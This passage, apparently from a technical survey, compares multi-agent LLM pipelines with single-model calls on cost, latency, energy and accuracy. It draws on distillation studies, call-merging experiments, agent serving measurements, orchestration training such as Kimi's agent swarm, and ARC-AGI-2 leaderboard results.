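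Some of the reasoning carried over to other tasks, since students trained only on GSM8K also did better on three quite different benchmarks. On QMSum, which tests summaries of meetings, Qwen3-8B's score for overlap with the reference summaries rose from 14.94 to 17.82 out of 100, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 13.05 to 14.92. Much less carried over in the smallest student.

The form of the training data probably affects transfer. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that students trained only on final answers tended to overfit, learning a narrow match between questions and answers that generalised poorly. In the counter experiments described above, networks that learned to skip their steps had a similar weakness.

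Training on final answers does sometimes transfer, though. Yu and colleagues trained their distilled judge on one collection of conversations, and on a different benchmark, MT-bench, it agreed with human experts 72.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the pipeline. The task was the same, and only the conversations differed. The judge still trailed GPT-4 on replies about reasoning, coding and information extraction.

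### Merging the calls without any training

Some pipelines can be reduced to one call using only a longer prompt. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, calls this compilation. Each role in the pipeline becomes a skill, a named operation with its own instructions. In a single call, the model then works through the skills in order and writes a labelled section for each.

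Li tested three pipelines built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The first breaks a mathematics problem into steps, solves it and verifies the solution. The second writes, criticises and repairs code. The third plans what information a question needs, extracts the facts, reasons over them and composes an answer. Each table entry shows the pipeline first and the single call second.

| Benchmark | Calls | Accuracy | Tokens | Wait |
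|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3 → 1 | 94% → 92% | 1,407 → 616 | 10.6 s → 7.5 s |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 3 → 1 | 100% → 100% | 1,400 → 749 | 7.2 s → 3.0 s |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 4 → 1 | 84% → 88% | 4,359 → 1,816 | 11.7 s → 4.6 s |

On average, the merged call used 54% fewer tokens, counting both input and output, and took 50% less time. Its accuracy ranged from 2 points lower to 4 points higher. The token and time savings imply a competitiveness penalty of about 2 in each, well below the bakery's 5.4 in money. The baseline used the same model and instructions, so the penalty covers only the extra tokens and time from keeping the calls separate.

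On GSM8K, merging the calls cut tokens by 56% but latency by only 29%, probably because most of the tokens saved were input that the separate calls had processed repeatedly. On HumanEval, latency fell by a larger percentage than tokens did, which suggests that the merged call also generated less output.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence. The 100% on HumanEval means only that the code was syntactically valid, not that it did the task. All the accuracies are even whole numbers, which would be consistent with a test of 50 questions per benchmark, where one answer changes the score by two points. The pipelines already scored 84% or more on the other two benchmarks, which left little room for hard questions to reveal differences between the designs. The comparison also lacks an ordinary prompt without roles, so it can't show whether the roles helped in either form.

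Merging calls can even slow a pipeline down. If the bakery merged its five calls into one, that call might read 1,500 tokens and write the same 1,500 tokens that the five calls wrote in total. The cost would fall from $0.027 to $0.018, but the wait would rise from 9 seconds to 15 because the three solver steps could no longer run in parallel.

The merged call still writes out the steps, so people can read them. But a program can no longer correct an error between calls, before later steps rely on it. The designer also can't hide the solver's working from the verifier, so the check is less independent than one made by a fresh call.

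### Pipelines that one prompt cannot reproduce

Li calls a merger faithful only if, for every input, the single call produces each possible output with the same probability as the pipeline. The paper gives three conditions for this: the pipeline's calls must be able to run in some order without losing information, depend on one shared history, and use the same model.

Pipelines with a fixed sequence of roles meet these conditions, as do those that send parts to several workers and combine the results, and loops between a writer and a critic. The conditions fail for designs that need any of the following:

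- Independent sampling. Five answers in one text are not five separate votes, since each later answer can copy an earlier one.
- Private information. In a single context, every role can see everything.
- Opposed roles. Li rules out debates in which one side argues for an answer and the other against it.
- Different models. A prompt can't give one model the abilities of another.

Even a pipeline that meets the conditions is unlikely to meet the standard exactly. The merged call reads the instructions for all its roles from the start, which could change how it carries out the first role. Li compares average accuracy, which is a much weaker test than checking whether the probabilities are identical.

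A single call can fail the standard by doing better than the pipeline. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-facts puzzle, one call with all the evidence differed from the debate by being far more accurate. Training can also get around some of the limits. *AgentArk* could distill debates, which Li's conditions exclude, because it aimed only for similar accuracy.

A single call also has to pick the right skill at each point. Merging helps only if choosing among skills adds less total overhead than communication between calls. With three or four skills in a fixed order, the choice is trivial. Li then tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that selection stayed accurate up to a critical size, then dropped sharply. The drop was worse when skills had similar descriptions. Grouping the skills and choosing a group first recovered some of the accuracy, but it adds another level of decisions.

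### A faster model inside the same pipeline

Distillation can also make a pipeline cheaper without removing any of its calls. *Towards Scalable Customization and Deployment of Multi-Agent Systems for Enterprise Applications* (Dashore, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot at the American bank Capital One that helps people shop for cars. Five roles, all using the same model, interpret each request, plan, evaluate the plan, execute it and explain the result, in that order. The evaluator can send a bad plan back.

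The team replaced that model, Llama 3 70B, with a 10-billion-weight student built by adding layers to Llama 3.1 8B. It first trained the student on about 5 trillion tokens of general and car-related text. It then generated conversations between the pipeline and a simulated customer, and used a model stronger than the teacher to rewrite the pipeline's outputs. Finally, it trained the student to produce the rewritten versions, then used preference training to favor them over the originals.

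Two further changes made the student faster. The first stores its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. The second is speculative decoding, in which a much smaller model guesses the next few tokens and the student checks them in parallel. The latency in the table is the time within which 90% of queries finished.

| Model in the pipeline | Latency | Queries per second | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 3.92 s | 1.46 | 1.00 |
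| Distilled 10B | 1.69 s | 3.40 | 2.33 |
| Distilled 10B, 8-bit | 1.60 s | 3.66 | 2.50 |
| Distilled 10B, 8-bit, speculative decoding | 0.92 s | 6.54 | 4.48 |

The total speedup of 4.48 is the product of a factor of 2.33 from distillation and a factor of 1.92 from faster serving. Only the first factor measures the benefit of distillation, since the team could have applied similar serving techniques to the 70B model. The student has one-seventh as many weights as the teacher, so an estimate based on weight count would have overstated the speedup from distillation about threefold.

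Quality did not drop in the team's tests. The student passed all 120 scenarios in a full-conversation stress test and beat the teacher at interpreting requests and planning. It had an advantage because it learned from the stronger model's corrections as well as from the pipeline. Dashore and colleagues tested it on simulated conversations like those in its training data, so its performance with unusual customers is less certain. A student that had completed only the first training stage, reading the extra text, failed nearly the whole stress test.

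The comparison doesn't include a single-call version of the chatbot, so the results can't be used to calculate a competitiveness penalty, but they do suggest how one might change. If the bakery cut its pipeline's cost per token by a factor of 2.33 while the rival single model stayed the same, a penalty of 5.4 would fall to 2.3. If the rival moved to the same small model, the penalty would return to 5.4. Keeping the reasoning external therefore becomes cheaper, but competitors with a single model can use the same technique.

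### Distilling into a program that needs no model

The student can be a program instead of a neural network. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) asked language models to write control programs for 27 tasks from a standard collection, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated robot walk. The language model starts from a simple working program, tries revisions, studies the results and keeps a revision only if it improves the score. The final program runs without any model calls.

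Zheng and colleagues compared these programs with neural networks trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and with ready-made decision models that choose an action at every step. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the starting programs averaged 0.204. The last column shows the time for the entire batch of tests.

| Method | Score | Time to build | Time to run the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemIf-4B, a decision model | 0.239 | none | 264,960 s |
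| PPO, a reinforcement-learning method | 0.656 | 5.1 h | 147 s |
| Program by Claude Opus 5 | 0.728 | 23.0 h | 96 s |
| Program by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.686 | 13.4 h | 88 s |
| Program by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.443 | 11.8 h | 62 s |

The best set of programs finished the tests about 2,760 times faster than SemIf-4B, which took almost 74 hours. The programs ran on an ordinary processor, while the neural networks had a graphics card. SemIf-4B is a much weaker system than the teacher, Claude Opus 5, and had no training on the tasks. The table doesn't show how much faster the programs are than the teacher, because it has no entry for Claude Opus 5 choosing each action itself.

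Zheng and colleagues do give a rule for that comparison. Let *C* be the score a system would get if delay cost nothing, and Λ the amount it loses by being slow. A program *S* does better in practice than its teacher *T* if

Λ(*T*) − Λ(*S*) > *C*(*T*) − *C*(*S*)

A language model that needs several seconds per decision can't balance a pole, however good its decisions are, so a cruder but faster program does better. If a question can wait until tomorrow, delay hardly matters for either system, and only the quality of the answers counts.

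The programs' lead over reinforcement learning in score is less certain than their lead in speed. On the 16 tasks with continuous controls, such as setting the force in a joint, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 0.633 and PPO scored 0.603. Most of the difference came from the 11 tasks with a fixed set of actions, where the scores were 0.864 and 0.733. PPO also had only one training run per task, of at most a million steps. Scores also depended on the harness. With GLM-5.3 as the language model, the average ranged from 0.466 to 0.722 across harnesses.

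Unlike a distilled neural network, a program has rules that a person can read and check before anyone uses it. External reasoning then costs almost nothing at the time of use, much as a short program would have replaced a million model calls in the Towers of Hanoi. But these tasks supply the program with a clean list of measurements and an automatic score, and none of them requires understanding a text. A program could compare the yearly cost of the bakery's three contracts, but a person or a model would still have to read the contracts and find the fuel surcharge.

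## Measured delay and token use in serving systems and products

The waiting times calculated so far assume that every model writes 100 tokens a second with no other delays. In practice, a pipeline shares its hardware with other users, depends on websites that may respond slowly, and sometimes gets stuck on one step. Most measurements of these effects come from agents, models that call a tool such as a search engine, read the result and choose the next step, often many times for one question.

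### Five designs on the same chips

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, compared four agent designs with a single call in which the model writes out its reasoning. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on one Nvidia A100 chip and the 70B version on eight. The agents answered questions using Wikipedia, shopped on a mock website, and solved mathematics and programming problems.

- ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls.
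- Reflexion does the same, but also reviews its attempts and tries again.
- LATS searches a tree of possible next steps and runs the branches in parallel.
- LLMCompiler plans its tool calls in advance, so that some can start while it is still planning.

The agents made 9.2 times as many model calls as the single-call design on average, and LATS made 71 calls per question. Model calls took 69.4% of the agents' time and tools took 30.2%. The tools' share varied widely between tasks because a Wikipedia lookup took 1.2 seconds and a click in the mock shop took 20 milliseconds.

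Model time and tool time rarely overlap, because the model has to write a request before the tool can run, and usually needs the result before it can continue. Even in LLMCompiler, which is designed to overlap them, they overlapped for only 18.2% of total time. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that with tool calls, waiting time is no longer proportional to the number of tokens generated.

With a larger model, tools may account for a much smaller share of the delay. *KARL* (2026) timed GPT-5.2 as a search agent on six benchmarks. The agent took an average of 52 seconds to reach the first usable token of its answer, with 49 seconds spent in the model and 3 seconds, or about 6%, in the tools.

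### Idle chips, long prompts and full memory

While an agent waits for a tool, the chip is idle unless it can process another request. When Kim and colleagues tested one request at a time, the chip was idle for up to 54.5% of the run on the Wikipedia and mathematics tasks. On average, decoding took 74.1% of the chip's time and prefill took 4.7%.

Prefill takes a small share of the time even though most of an agent's tokens are input. Prompts for the Wikipedia questions began at about 1,000 tokens and grew to three or four times that length as the agent added its earlier output and the tools' results. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) likewise found that the vast majority of the tokens its web agents used were input. But prefill takes much less time per token than decoding, so an agent's waiting time depends mostly on how many tokens it generates. Kim and colleagues also had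 caching switched on, which cut prefill time by 60.1% and the total response time of the model calls by 15.7%.

Long prompts also take up memory. The key-value cache of an agent's request was on average 3 times as large as a single call's, and 5.4 times as large in the worst case. A server can batch only as many requests as fit in its memory, so one user's long context can reduce the number of other users the server can handle at once.

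### What happens on a busy server

A server with many users can fill the idle time with other users' requests. When Kim and colleagues ran ReAct on one Wikipedia question at a time, each took 9.6 seconds, a throughput of about 0.1 questions a second. Running many questions at once raised throughput 25-fold, to 2.6 a second, but roughly doubled the average wait. The gain was smaller in the mock shop, from 0.19 to 1.2 requests a second, because its fast tools left less idle time to fill.

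The same chip could answer 6.4 ordinary chat messages a second. At full load, a Wikipedia question took about 2.5 times as much chip time as a chat message, and a shopping task took 5.3 times as much. The chat messages came from ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and were different and mostly easier tasks, so these ratios don't measure a competitiveness penalty. They suggest that an agent that makes several calls can use much less chip time than its waiting time implies.

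These throughputs depend on caching, which raised ReAct's throughput 5.6-fold on average but the chat workload's by only 3%. Without caching, the server keeps stopping to reprocess some agent's long history, and every other request has to wait. The benefit to the whole server was therefore far larger than the 15.7% saving for an individual request.

### Energy and the price of trying again

Kim and colleagues also measured the energy each design used on Wikipedia questions, choosing the settings that gave the highest accuracy.

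| Model and design | Correct | Wait | Energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, chat message | n/a | 4 s | 0.32 Wh |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.5 Wh |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.8 Wh |
| 70B, chat message | n/a | 6 s | 2.55 Wh |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.4 Wh |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.5 Wh |

The agents used 62 to 137 times as much energy as a chat message. The comparison is again between different tasks, and each request ran alone on the hardware. Kim and colleagues multiplied the agents' energy use per query by 71.4 million queries a day and estimated a power demand of up to a gigawatt. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out batching, which could greatly reduce the demand.

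The small model with LATS was more accurate than the large model with Reflexion, took about half the time and used a fifteenth of the energy. Its accuracy was close to that of the large model with LATS. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference between 80% and 82% is one question.

Reflexion retries in sequence, and the returns diminish quickly. Increasing latency from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds raised accuracy by 4 points, but from 56 seconds, another 4 points took 269.5 more seconds. LATS can explore branches in parallel. Increasing the branches per step from one to 16 raised accuracy by 14.4 points and shortened the average wait by 196 seconds, because the search found a good answer sooner. The extra branches also meant many more simultaneous requests, so the wait might not shorten on a server already at capacity.

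### Stragglers

Average waiting times don't show how slow the slowest requests are. The slowest 5% of chat messages took more than 9.7 seconds, compared with 20.7 seconds for ReAct on Wikipedia questions and 50.8 seconds in the mock shop. When Kim and colleagues allowed ReAct more steps per question, accuracy and the average wait eventually levelled off, but the 95th percentile wait kept rising because ReAct used every allowed step on a few questions it could not solve.

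Slow calls are a particular problem for a pipeline that has to wait for all its parallel calls, because one slow call delays the whole run. If each of *n* calls independently has a 5% chance of being slow, the chance that at least one is slow is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% with five calls, 40% with ten and 64% with twenty.

### Lower cost does not guarantee a shorter wait

Most automated methods for designing multi-agent systems try to raise accuracy and lower total cost. But removing a call that is not on the critical path lowers cost without reducing latency. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) presents LAMaS, which learns to shorten the critical path.

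For each question, LAMaS chooses which calls to make and in what order. During training, it applies a penalty for slowness to each call. If the whole run takes time *T* and the longest chain passing through a call takes ℓ, that call gets a fraction ℓ/*T* of the penalty. In a 10-second run, a call on the critical path gets the full penalty, while one whose longest chain takes 4 seconds gets 40% of it. Training also gives accuracy more weight whenever it falls below a set floor. After training, a small network monitors the calls as they finish and cancels the remaining ones if the answers so far seem good enough.

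The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. All methods used GPT-4o mini. GDesigner, AgentDropout and MaAS are other multi-agent systems that learn their own structure.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 questions | Wait | Tokens written on the critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 50.6% | $0.64 | 10.2 s | 491 |
| Written reasoning | 51.2% | $1.02 | 21.0 s | 992 |
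| Vote over several answers | 51.9% | $4.24 | 27.6 s | 1,340 |
| GDesigner | 50.8% | $3.02 | 60.7 s | 3,155 |
| AgentDropout | 52.5% | $9.72 | 176.4 s | 8,693 |
| MaAS | 52.7% | $6.54 | 109.9 s | 5,602 |
| LAMaS | 53.3% | $2.87 | 28.4 s | 1,452 |

LAMaS costs only 5% less than GDesigner but takes less than half as long. The vote costs 40% more than GDesigner but takes less than half as long, because its samples run in parallel. In every row, dividing the tokens on the critical path by the delay gives about 50 tokens a second, so the length of that path accounts for nearly all the delay for these tasks.

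LAMaS costs 2.8 times as much and takes 1.35 times as long as a single call that writes out its reasoning. Their accuracies are close enough for these ratios to give a rough estimate of the competitiveness penalty. The penalty could well be higher against a distilled model, because the model used for the single call had no special training.

Shi and colleagues report that LAMaS reduces latency by 55.6% to 75.6% across four benchmarks compared with MaAS, the most accurate competing system but not always the fastest. Compared with the fastest competing system on each benchmark, the reduction is 53% to 68%. Much of the reduction doesn't come from the latency penalty used in training. On school mathematics, MaAS took 48.1 seconds and LAMaS took 11.7, but a version of LAMaS trained without the penalty took 15.8.

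On the other three benchmarks, LAMaS was 4 to 9 points more accurate than the vote and cheaper, unlike most of the multi-agent systems in the equal-budget studies. But it had the advantage of learning its structure from each benchmark's training questions, and it could run tests on the programming tasks, while the vote used the model as it was.

Adding just a latency penalty to the training reward, without the accuracy floor, the uneven penalties or the network that cancels calls, gave accuracy 1.3 to 5.3 points lower than the full system. It shortened the wait by only 2% to 11% compared with using no latency penalty.

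### Saving tokens by adding a supervisor

Some pipelines waste most of their tokens on dead ends. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a supervisor to Smolagent, an existing multi-agent system. A simple filter, which needs no model, looks for errors, repetitive behaviour and very long tool outputs. When it finds one, it calls the supervising model, which can shorten the output, suggest a better approach, order a check or let the agent carry on.

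On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the supervisor reduced average token use per question from 528,000 to 371,000, with accuracy unchanged at 50.9%. Each intervention is an extra model call that the agent has to wait for, so it adds delay unless it saves enough later steps. The 30% reduction in tokens therefore does not imply a 30% shorter wait.

The supervised system still used three times as many tokens as CodeAgent, a single agent that used 120,000 tokens and answered 40% of questions correctly. Another multi-agent system, AWorld, answered 60% correctly with 128,000 tokens. AWorld may have had better tools, since Lin and colleagues chose Smolagent partly because it relies little on powerful ones. Either way, much of Smolagent's token use comes more from its particular design than from splitting up work in general.

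A supervisor can also work alongside the agents without delaying them. In *LogAct* (2026), six agents added type annotations to a large Python codebase while a supervisor periodically read their logs and sent them messages. It passed on fixes that one agent had found and warned agents when they were working on the same files. The group did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens. This was a single large task with a lot of repeated work for a supervisor to prevent.

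### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic built a multi-agent pipeline into its Claude product to answer research questions. A lead agent plans the work and creates subagents, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent can then start another round of searches. A final agent adds citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives several figures, all self-reported.

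| Reported result | Baseline |
|---|---|
| A single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens | Ordinary chat |
| A multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many tokens | Ordinary chat |
| Score 90.2% higher on an internal research test | One Claude Opus 4 agent |
| Research time up to 90% shorter on complex questions | Anthropic's own earlier agents, which searched sequentially |

Dividing 15 by 4 suggests that a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. But people probably give the multi-agent system harder questions, so this ratio doesn't measure how many more tokens it would use on the same questions.

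The comparison that showed the gain in quality also used unequal token budgets. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens. In its analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with a similar budget might therefore close part of the gap, if its context could hold everything it read. The comparison used Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, and newer models could give different results.

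Time fell by 90% because the lead agent began to run three to five subagents in parallel and each subagent began to call three or more tools at once. A single agent can also call tools in parallel, so only part of this saving requires a pipeline.

Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question, and vague instructions led several subagents to run the same search. Anthropic now tells the lead agent how much effort to use, from one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact to more than ten subagents for complex research. In the system described in 2025, the lead agent still waited for every subagent in a round before continuing, so one slow subagent could delay the whole round.

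### Learning how to split the work

Anthropic's system uses written instructions to guide how the model splits a task. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, instead trained its model to split tasks. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a main agent, the orchestrator, which creates subagents and assigns their tasks. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator, because if the subagents were trained too, it would be hard to tell whether the plan or a subagent had caused a wrong answer.

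The reward during training is

*r* = λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The first term rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. The second rewards subagents that finish their tasks, which discourages the orchestrator from creating pointless ones to collect the first reward. The third depends on the quality of the final result. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so eventually only the third term remains.

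Moonshot limits the length of each run by counting what it calls critical steps. For each stage, it adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent, then sums the stages. If the main agent takes one step to launch ten subagents that take eight steps each, the stage has 81 steps in total but only nine critical ones. Ten more subagents of the same length would nearly double the work without adding a critical step, whereas one subagent that took 30 steps would raise the count from nine to 31. The limit therefore encourages evenly divided work but does little to limit total cost.

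Moonshot reports that the swarm reached target scores 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single K2.5 agent on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many pieces of information. The advantage grew as the target rose from 30% to 70%. Across that range, the single agent's time rose from 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. The swarm's final score was also higher, at 79.0% compared with 72.7%.

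On BrowseComp, the swarm scored 78.4% and the single agent 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded old history when its context filled up scored 74.9%. Most of the swarm's gain on this test may therefore come from keeping contexts short, which doesn't require parallel workers.

According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot compares the swarm's scores and execution time with those of the single agent but doesn't give total tokens, so readers can't work out how the speed-up affects token use. Moonshot reported all these figures itself. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot has published too little detail for others to reproduce the training. Training for Kimi K3, a later model, penalises runs that exceed a token budget, according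 to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026).

*SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators and measured how much time they saved by running subagents in parallel. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate of parallel work, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with a slightly lower rate. Running many subagents at once helps little if they repeat one another's work or wait for the same result.

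### When a parallel pipeline finishes first

A rough formula gives the point at which a parallel pipeline becomes faster. Let a single run write *W* tokens, and let a pipeline divide the same writing among *n* workers. The slowest worker takes σ times as long as the average one, and the overhead *h* covers everything else on the critical path, expressed in tokens. The pipeline finishes first if

*W*(1 − σ/*n*) > *h*

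In the bakery's pipeline, the split and the merge write 600 tokens. The two extra calls on the critical path also take about a second each to start, equivalent to another 200 tokens at 100 tokens a second, so *h* is 800. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a vote over parallel answers took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as one answer, probably in part because it had to wait for the longest. With σ at 1.5, three workers are faster only if the single run would write more than 1,600 tokens, and ten workers only if it would write more than about 940. The bakery's distilled model writes only 400 tokens, which is less than *h*, so the pipeline would be slower with any number of workers.

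Slow tools lower the threshold for using parallel workers. A hundred Wikipedia lookups at 1.2 seconds each take two minutes in sequence, but ten workers could finish them in 12 seconds. If all the lookups are known in advance, a single agent can send them together without a pipeline. Workers help most when each has to use one result to choose its next search. In Anthropic's example, a multi-agent system found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while a single agent failed with slow, sequential searches. Anthropic considers most coding tasks less suitable because fewer of their parts are independent.

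A parallel pipeline can also be worth its cost when there is a deadline. In *SoL-Pi* (2026), agents had two hours to make a small program run in as few machine cycles as possible. A single agent reached 1,333 cycles for $39.20. A swarm reached 1,127 for $60.11, which is 15% fewer cycles for 53% more money. However, a swarm with a less efficient harness did worse than the single agent at about twice the cost, reaching 1,366 cycles for $82.12.

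Swarms of agents can use hundreds of millions of tokens. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, swarms of 5 agents used 173 to 271 million tokens and swarms of 48 used 936 to 979 million. The larger swarms did better on final results and elapsed time, but when they had used only as many tokens as two agents working separately, their results were worse than the two agents' results. Token use can also be hard to predict. In *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026), one run created 187 subagents and generated 7.2 million tokens, nearly half of Claude Sonnet 5's output in the study. At $10 per million output tokens, that run's output alone would cost $72.

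## Public leaderboards that price pipelines and single models on the same tasks

Many of the figures for research agents and swarms came from the companies that build them, which chose the tasks and often left out the price. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, tests pipelines and single models on the same puzzles and publishes a score and a cost per puzzle. Its results show how long a pipeline keeps its lead and, in some cases, the cost of running the model that overtook it.

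Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses and no credit for a partly correct grid.

ARC Prize tests entries on 120 semi-private puzzles that developers don't see and publishes another 120. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report. The average human test-taker scores 60%, according to the news site The Decoder.

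### Poetiq's loop and Land's 29 attempts

Poetiq, a start-up, took the lead on 5 December 2025 with a program built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Tom's Guide's *This tiny AI startup just crushed Google's Gemini 3* describes a loop that generates, criticises, refines and verifies an answer without retraining the model. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about $30 per puzzle. The best ordinary model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

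Two months later an independent researcher passed Poetiq by almost 19 points. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a pipeline that attempts the whole puzzle up to 29 times and then has judges read all the attempts. GPT-5.2 makes 21 of the attempts, Gemini 3 makes seven and Claude Opus 4.5 makes one. In some attempts the model receives the grids as numbers, in some it receives them as a slightly distorted picture, and in others it writes a program that turns one grid into the other.

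The pipeline starts with eight attempts and stops there if they largely agree. Otherwise it runs the other 21. Three GPT-5.2 judges then each read every attempt and its reasoning, in a prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens, and pick a first and second choice. The harness gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and submits the two answers with the most points.

The table shows how Land's system spent $2,390 on the public puzzles.

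| Part of the pipeline | Runs per test grid | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts from text | up to 8 | 25% |
| Attempts from pictures | up to 10 | 20% |
| Attempts by writing code | up to 11 | 43% |
| Judges | 3 | 13% |

Some of the 120 public puzzles have more than one test grid, so the run covered 167 grids. The pipeline stopped early on 37 grids and solved 36 of those. It solved 92 of the other 130 (71%).

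By Land's analysis, a simple vote over the same attempts would have solved 120 grids. The judges solved eight more, seven by picking an answer that most attempts had missed and one by combining parts of several wrong answers. This added almost 5 points to the score and $309 to the cost, or 15% on top of the cost of the attempts. Land did not test spending the same money on about four more attempts per grid and then voting, but more votes would probably not have solved the seven grids on which the majority was wrong.

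Land also tried decomposing the task, with one call to identify the objects in the grid, a second to describe the transformation and a third to solve the puzzle. He dropped this approach because the handovers between calls were brittle and the answers became too similar. His system is therefore evidence more about external sampling and judging than about decomposition.

### How long the leads lasted

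The table lists the main results by date. Land's copy of the leaderboard, from 3 February 2026, supplies the costs and the scores up to that day. Most of the later scores come from AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results. The February score for Deep Think, Google's setting for harder problems, comes from IntuitionLabs, and the last row comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| Date | System | Design | Score | Cost per puzzle on 3 February 2026 |
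|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | sold as one model | 45.1% | $77.16 |
| 5 Dec 2025 | Poetiq, on Gemini 3 Pro | pipeline | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2, highest effort | single model | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | sold as one model | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 3 Feb 2026 | Land, mainly on GPT-5.2 | pipeline | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | single model | 69.2% | later entry |
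| 12 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | sold as one model | 84.6% | later entry |
| 19 Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | single model | 77.1% | later entry |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | single model | 73.3% | later entry |
| 16 Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | single model | 75.8% | later entry |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | single model | over 90% | later entry |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | single model | 90.4% | later entry |

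Poetiq led for six days before GPT-5.2 Pro matched its score at about half the price, a cost ratio of 1.9. GPT-5.2 came within 1.1 points of Poetiq, little more than one puzzle out of 120, at a sixteenth of the price. A buyer who would accept that difference could consider the pipeline 16 times as expensive as a single model.

Land's system led for nine days after its official result appeared, until the new Deep Think passed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed it a week later. Land had submitted the system on 15 December, seven weeks before the result appeared, so the lead lasted about two months when measured from submission.

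This test has 120 puzzles, so a score near 73% has a standard error of about 4 points, and scores a few points apart are hard to rank. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore already have been as good as Land's pipeline two days after his result.

Earlier, in November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and the Deep Think preview had likewise far outperformed two older pipelines, by Pang and by Berman, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025).

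### What the overtaking models cost

The cost ratio for Land's pipeline can only be estimated from the prices of similar models. In February, GPT-5.2 at its two highest effort settings and Claude Opus 4.5 cost between $1.39 and $2.40 per puzzle. If Gemini 3.1 Pro, the ordinary model that overtook Land's pipeline, cost about as much, the pipeline was 16 to 28 times as expensive. The ratio against Deep Think could be much lower, because Deep Think's preview had cost twice as much as the pipeline.

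Land's official price also includes a lot of waste. On the public puzzles, the system scored 76.1% at $19.69 per puzzle, half the official figure. Land attributes the higher official price mainly to faults in OpenAI's service during that test. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216 of 14,106 requests to GPT-5.2 succeeded. At $19.69 per puzzle, the estimated ratio falls to between 8 and 14.

By July the gap had probably widened again. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts GPT-5.6 above 90% at a "negligible cost per task".

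These are all list prices, not hardware costs. The $77.16 for the Deep Think preview is less certain than the others because ARC Prize estimated it from Gemini 3 Pro's prices before Google had released the product, according to a note in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. According to the same page, the leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That is about $83 per puzzle for 120 puzzles, so a more expensive pipeline would not appear.

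ARC Prize's chart plots scores against cost and doesn't show latency, but the structure of Land's pipeline allows a rough estimate. If each batch runs in parallel, the pipeline has three stages in sequence: the first eight attempts, the other 21, and the judges. It might then take about three times as long as one GPT-5.2 call, a much smaller ratio than that of their costs. Attempts that write and repair code take longer because they make several calls in sequence. Requests that the server rejects also add time, and in Land's public run, each successful GPT-5.2 request took more than six tries on average.

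### A newer model inside the pipeline

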